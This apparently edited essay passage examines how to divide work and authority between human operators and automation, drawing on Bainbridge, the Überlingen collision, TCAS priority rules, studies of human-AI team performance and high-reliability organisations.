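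Bainbridge objects that dividing tasks this way ignores how the person and the machine work together. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. For example, the list would give cruising to the autopilot, which holds a steady course better, and emergencies to the pilot, who improvises better. Each choice looks right by itself, but pilots who never fly by hand in cruise get no practice for an emergency there, a problem the crew of Air France flight 447 faced.

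The 1951 report had already urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down, and it recommended giving operators active roles. Bainbridge's objection therefore applies more to how engineers later used the list than to the report it came from.

She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't feasible. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

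In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose a "cliff-edge" principle, under which a person should stay in active control of a task until automation can take it over completely, with perfect reliability. Until then, they say, engineers should use the technology to inform the person. For example, a car could warn its driver that it is closing on the vehicle ahead, but leave the braking to the driver. Young and Stanton make an exception for small sub-tasks, such as stability control, that need little conscious thought or faster reactions than people have.

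This principle would prevent many botched takeovers, but no test could show that a system was perfectly reliable. Taken literally, the principle would also keep driverless taxis off the road even if they crashed much less often than human drivers. A more workable version would require only that the automation never depend on someone taking over at short notice.

### How much time is there to respond?

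Bainbridge also divides work by how quickly a failure develops, with operators handling failures that give them minutes to think and automation handling those that take only seconds. If engineers cannot make the automatic response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. She adds that a system should shut itself down automatically whenever that is simple and cheap. If operators would have to take more steps than they have time for, the machine should do some of them.

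The power surge at Chernobyl took seconds, and the automatic shutdown could make it worse. By Bainbridge's standard, nobody should have built the reactor in that form.

Three Mile Island is harder to fit into her scheme. The plant already divided the work roughly as she recommends, with automatic pumps to replace lost water at once and a crew to find the leak. The core melted because the crew was also able to override the pumps and turned them down. Speed can determine whether people or automation should act first, but not whether the other should be allowed to overrule that action.

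The rule also requires designers to know how fast a failure will develop, but an unanticipated failure may develop faster than any they planned for. Boeing, for example, wrongly assumed that pilots would respond in time to a fault in the 737 MAX's software.

### Should automation fail obviously or gracefully?

Later versions of the Fitts list credit people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually. Bainbridge warns designers not to copy this in machines, because she wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Her advice seems to conflict with Woods's case for graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch performance when something unexpected happens.

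The leaking tank described earlier shows how to reconcile them. Its pump keeps up with a growing leak for ten hours and then reaches its limit of 10 litres a minute. If the pump then stopped and sounded an alarm, the failure would be obvious, but the tank would lose 630 litres over the next hour. If the pump kept running at full power without an alarm, the tank would lose only 30 litres in that hour, but the operator might not notice.

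A better design would keep the pump running and sound an alarm when it reached 80% of its capacity. The alarm would come after eight hours, two hours before the water level began to fall. The operator could use that time to find the leak or connect another pump. Woods similarly recommends that people and machines adapt before they reach saturation, and warns that transfers of control can be late and abrupt when automation is hard to reconfigure.

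A system can follow both Bainbridge's advice, which concerns what the operator can see, and Woods's, which concerns how much capacity is left. But designers can add alarms only for limits they know about. The image classifier that mistook cows on a beach for camels had no indicator to show that it was operating outside the conditions it could handle.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The Boeing's crew followed it, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted their TCAS.

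TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. At high altitude it gives a traffic alert about 48 seconds beforehand. At about 35 seconds it issues an advisory to climb or descend, and the two aircraft's units coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. A crash study, FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the American aviation regulator, gives this sequence:

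| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, while the controller is busy at another screen |
| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot again points out the advisory to climb |

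The copilot had already objected once, and the commander had replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller then told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to their right, but it was approaching from the left.

The controller was working alone at two screens about ten feet apart, and a late arrival at another airport had drawn him away from the two aircraft. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and the main telephone line. A German controller saw the danger but could not reach him because of an error in the backup telephone system. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, says the company's managers had for years tolerated having one controller on duty while the other rested.

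The crews had learned different rules. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing operator's manual clearly required its crews to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's guide was ambiguous, calling TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control while emphasising that crews should obey it.

The aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed TCAS, and they would probably also have missed each other if both crews had put the controller first. They collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed at its assigned 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Instead, both aircraft descended because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

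The investigators concluded that a TCAS advisory must have the highest priority. It appears only when other safeguards, including the controller, have failed to keep the aircraft apart, and there may be no time to discuss it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says advisories override everything except fundamental dangers such as hitting the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization now also puts TCAS above the controller.

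### Why no fixed rule always works

Giving automation the last word would probably have prevented the Überlingen collision, but it would have been the wrong rule in other cases. This table compares what would probably have happened if either the machine or the person always prevailed:

| Case | Was the automation right? | If the machine always prevailed | If the person always prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
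| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | The pumps protect the core | The crew cuts the flow and the core melts |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Yes | The aircraft move apart | The crew descends into the Boeing |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | No | The false attack warning stands | Petrov reports a malfunction |
| Qantas flight 72, 2008 | No | The software keeps acting on false readings | The pilots regain control |
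| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | No | The battery fires on friendly aircraft | The crew trusts the system, so the result is the same |

Each rule works in two of the five cases, and neither works in the Patriot case. Because these are famous incidents, we can't infer from the tie which rule would work more often. The Patriot case shows that the right to overrule a machine doesn't help people who have no reason to doubt it.

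Designers can still choose a sensible default for each particular task by comparing the cost of the two possible errors. If *F* is the harm from obeying a false warning and *M* is the harm from ignoring a true one, obeying does less harm on average when the chance that the warning is true is greater than:

*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, a pilot should obey TCAS even when the chance of a real conflict is only about 1 in 10,000. If launching missiles at a false warning is ten times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, an officer would need to be more than 91% sure. Petrov put the odds at about even. (Both cost ratios are invented.)

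This explains why a pilot should usually obey a collision warning immediately and an officer should question a missile warning. It helps less in unanticipated conditions, where nobody knows how likely a warning is to be true.

Everyone needs to know the default, whatever it is. Woods summarises a re-analysis of aviation incidents in which Rayo and colleagues also found that crews could be unsure who or what had authority over a function. Automation sometimes overruled crews' attempts to fix a problem, but crews also played a central role in correcting automation when it went wrong.

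### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether keeping both the person and the machine involved combines their strengths. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Combinations of people and automation did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). It was 0.27 for tasks that required choosing between set options. Creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19, but this came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

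When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

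They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same AI accuracy and interface for different tasks. The last column here is a calculation of how well the pair could have done if their errors were independent and the person always knew whom to believe:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | With perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
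| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, a person and the AI together could have done better than either alone. People achieved most of that potential gain in the bird task, but in the hotel review task they did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

A later analysis reached a similar overall result for generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and extract results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. This second comparison is based on 171 results from 54 experiments, and removing outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The agents could have made errors that the small human audits missed.

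In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether this helped. The newer analysis also found that explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas in the 2024 analysis they had made no significant difference. Both findings come from exploratory comparisons between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

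Neither analysis shows that a company should remove operators from a dangerous plant. The experiments mostly measured average performance, but the operator's main purpose may be to handle conditions outside the machine's competence envelope. For example, a machine might succeed in 95% of ordinary cases, and adding a person might lower this to 93%. Outside the envelope, the machine might always fail while the pair succeeds 60% of the time. The pair would then succeed more often overall if more than about 3% of cases fell outside the envelope. If failures there did 100 times as much harm as ordinary failures, the pair would be safer if more than about one case in 3,000 fell outside it.

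Many tests also score only the first answer and ignore the chance to correct it. In *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) point out that if a task fails 5% of the time and recovery fails in 5% of those cases, the overall failure rate is only 0.25%. Recovery will often be harder in practice, because whatever caused the error may still be present.

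### Training people to follow rules and to depart from them

Überlingen is an argument for immediate obedience, but in the simulated nuclear emergencies, crews solved problems by departing from their procedures. In *Solving the brittleness problem*, Mohrmann (2026) argues that pilots need to be able to do both. Standard procedures have helped to reduce the accident rate in flying, which was 1.13 per million flights in 2019, about 60% lower than in 2001. But crews who mostly practise compliance may lose the ability to adapt, so that both the crew and the automation are brittle.

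Mohrmann proposes training pilots to question their assumptions and generate explanations when a situation is ambiguous, while still following procedures when it is clear. But it can be hard for pilots to know which kind of situation they are in. The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions and 36 seconds, so which instruction to follow should have been settled before take-off. Mohrmann discusses the idea alongside seven accidents, but these cannot show that such training would work.

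### Can a good organisation make both safer?

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, treats the operator, the machine and the organisation around them as a single system. The computer scientist draws on studies of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants with few accidents. Researchers identified five habits they share:

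- They expect failures they have not yet seen, study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a reason to look harder.
- They seek several explanations for an event and employ people with different expertise.
- They always have a small group that understands the current state of the operation.
- They practise improvising and forming new teams to deal with surprises.
- They let anyone halt operations and leave decisions to those with the relevant expertise.

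Several of these habits were missing in the accidents described earlier. A company that took near misses seriously would have sent the Davis-Besse memo, and a second controller in Zurich might have noticed the two aircraft. Dietterich also cites Scharre's account of how the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner.

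Dietterich wants AI systems to support these habits by checking for anomalies, combining several different models, and routing problems to the right people. He also says organisations should not use AI where they cannot handle its errors. At 15 public events, face recognition helped police in South Wales catch 234 wanted people but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Staff could cope with that error rate if they had time to check each match, but an officer with a body camera would not have that time while facing an armed suspect.

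Perrow's theory of normal accidents is the main objection to this approach. If accidents are unavoidable in complex, tightly coupled systems, good habits can delay them but not prevent them. Research on high-reliability organisations, which was partly a response to Perrow, shows that some organisations can give operators freedom to act while keeping managers closely involved.

The good records of these organisations are weaker evidence that their habits prevent accidents. If 1,000 organisations each had a 1% chance of a disaster every year, about 818 would have none in 20 years. Researchers who studied only those 818 would find shared habits whether or not the habits had helped. To judge whether the habits helped, they would also need to know how many organisations with the same habits had disasters.

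Dietterich's most ambitious proposal is that AI should monitor the human team for problems such as overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations when it finds them. This might have helped at Chernobyl if the system had intervened while the reactor could still shut down safely. But a crew that is right to persist can look stubborn, and halting is not always safe, especially in flight. The monitor could also be brittle, so the organisation would still have to decide who could overrule it.
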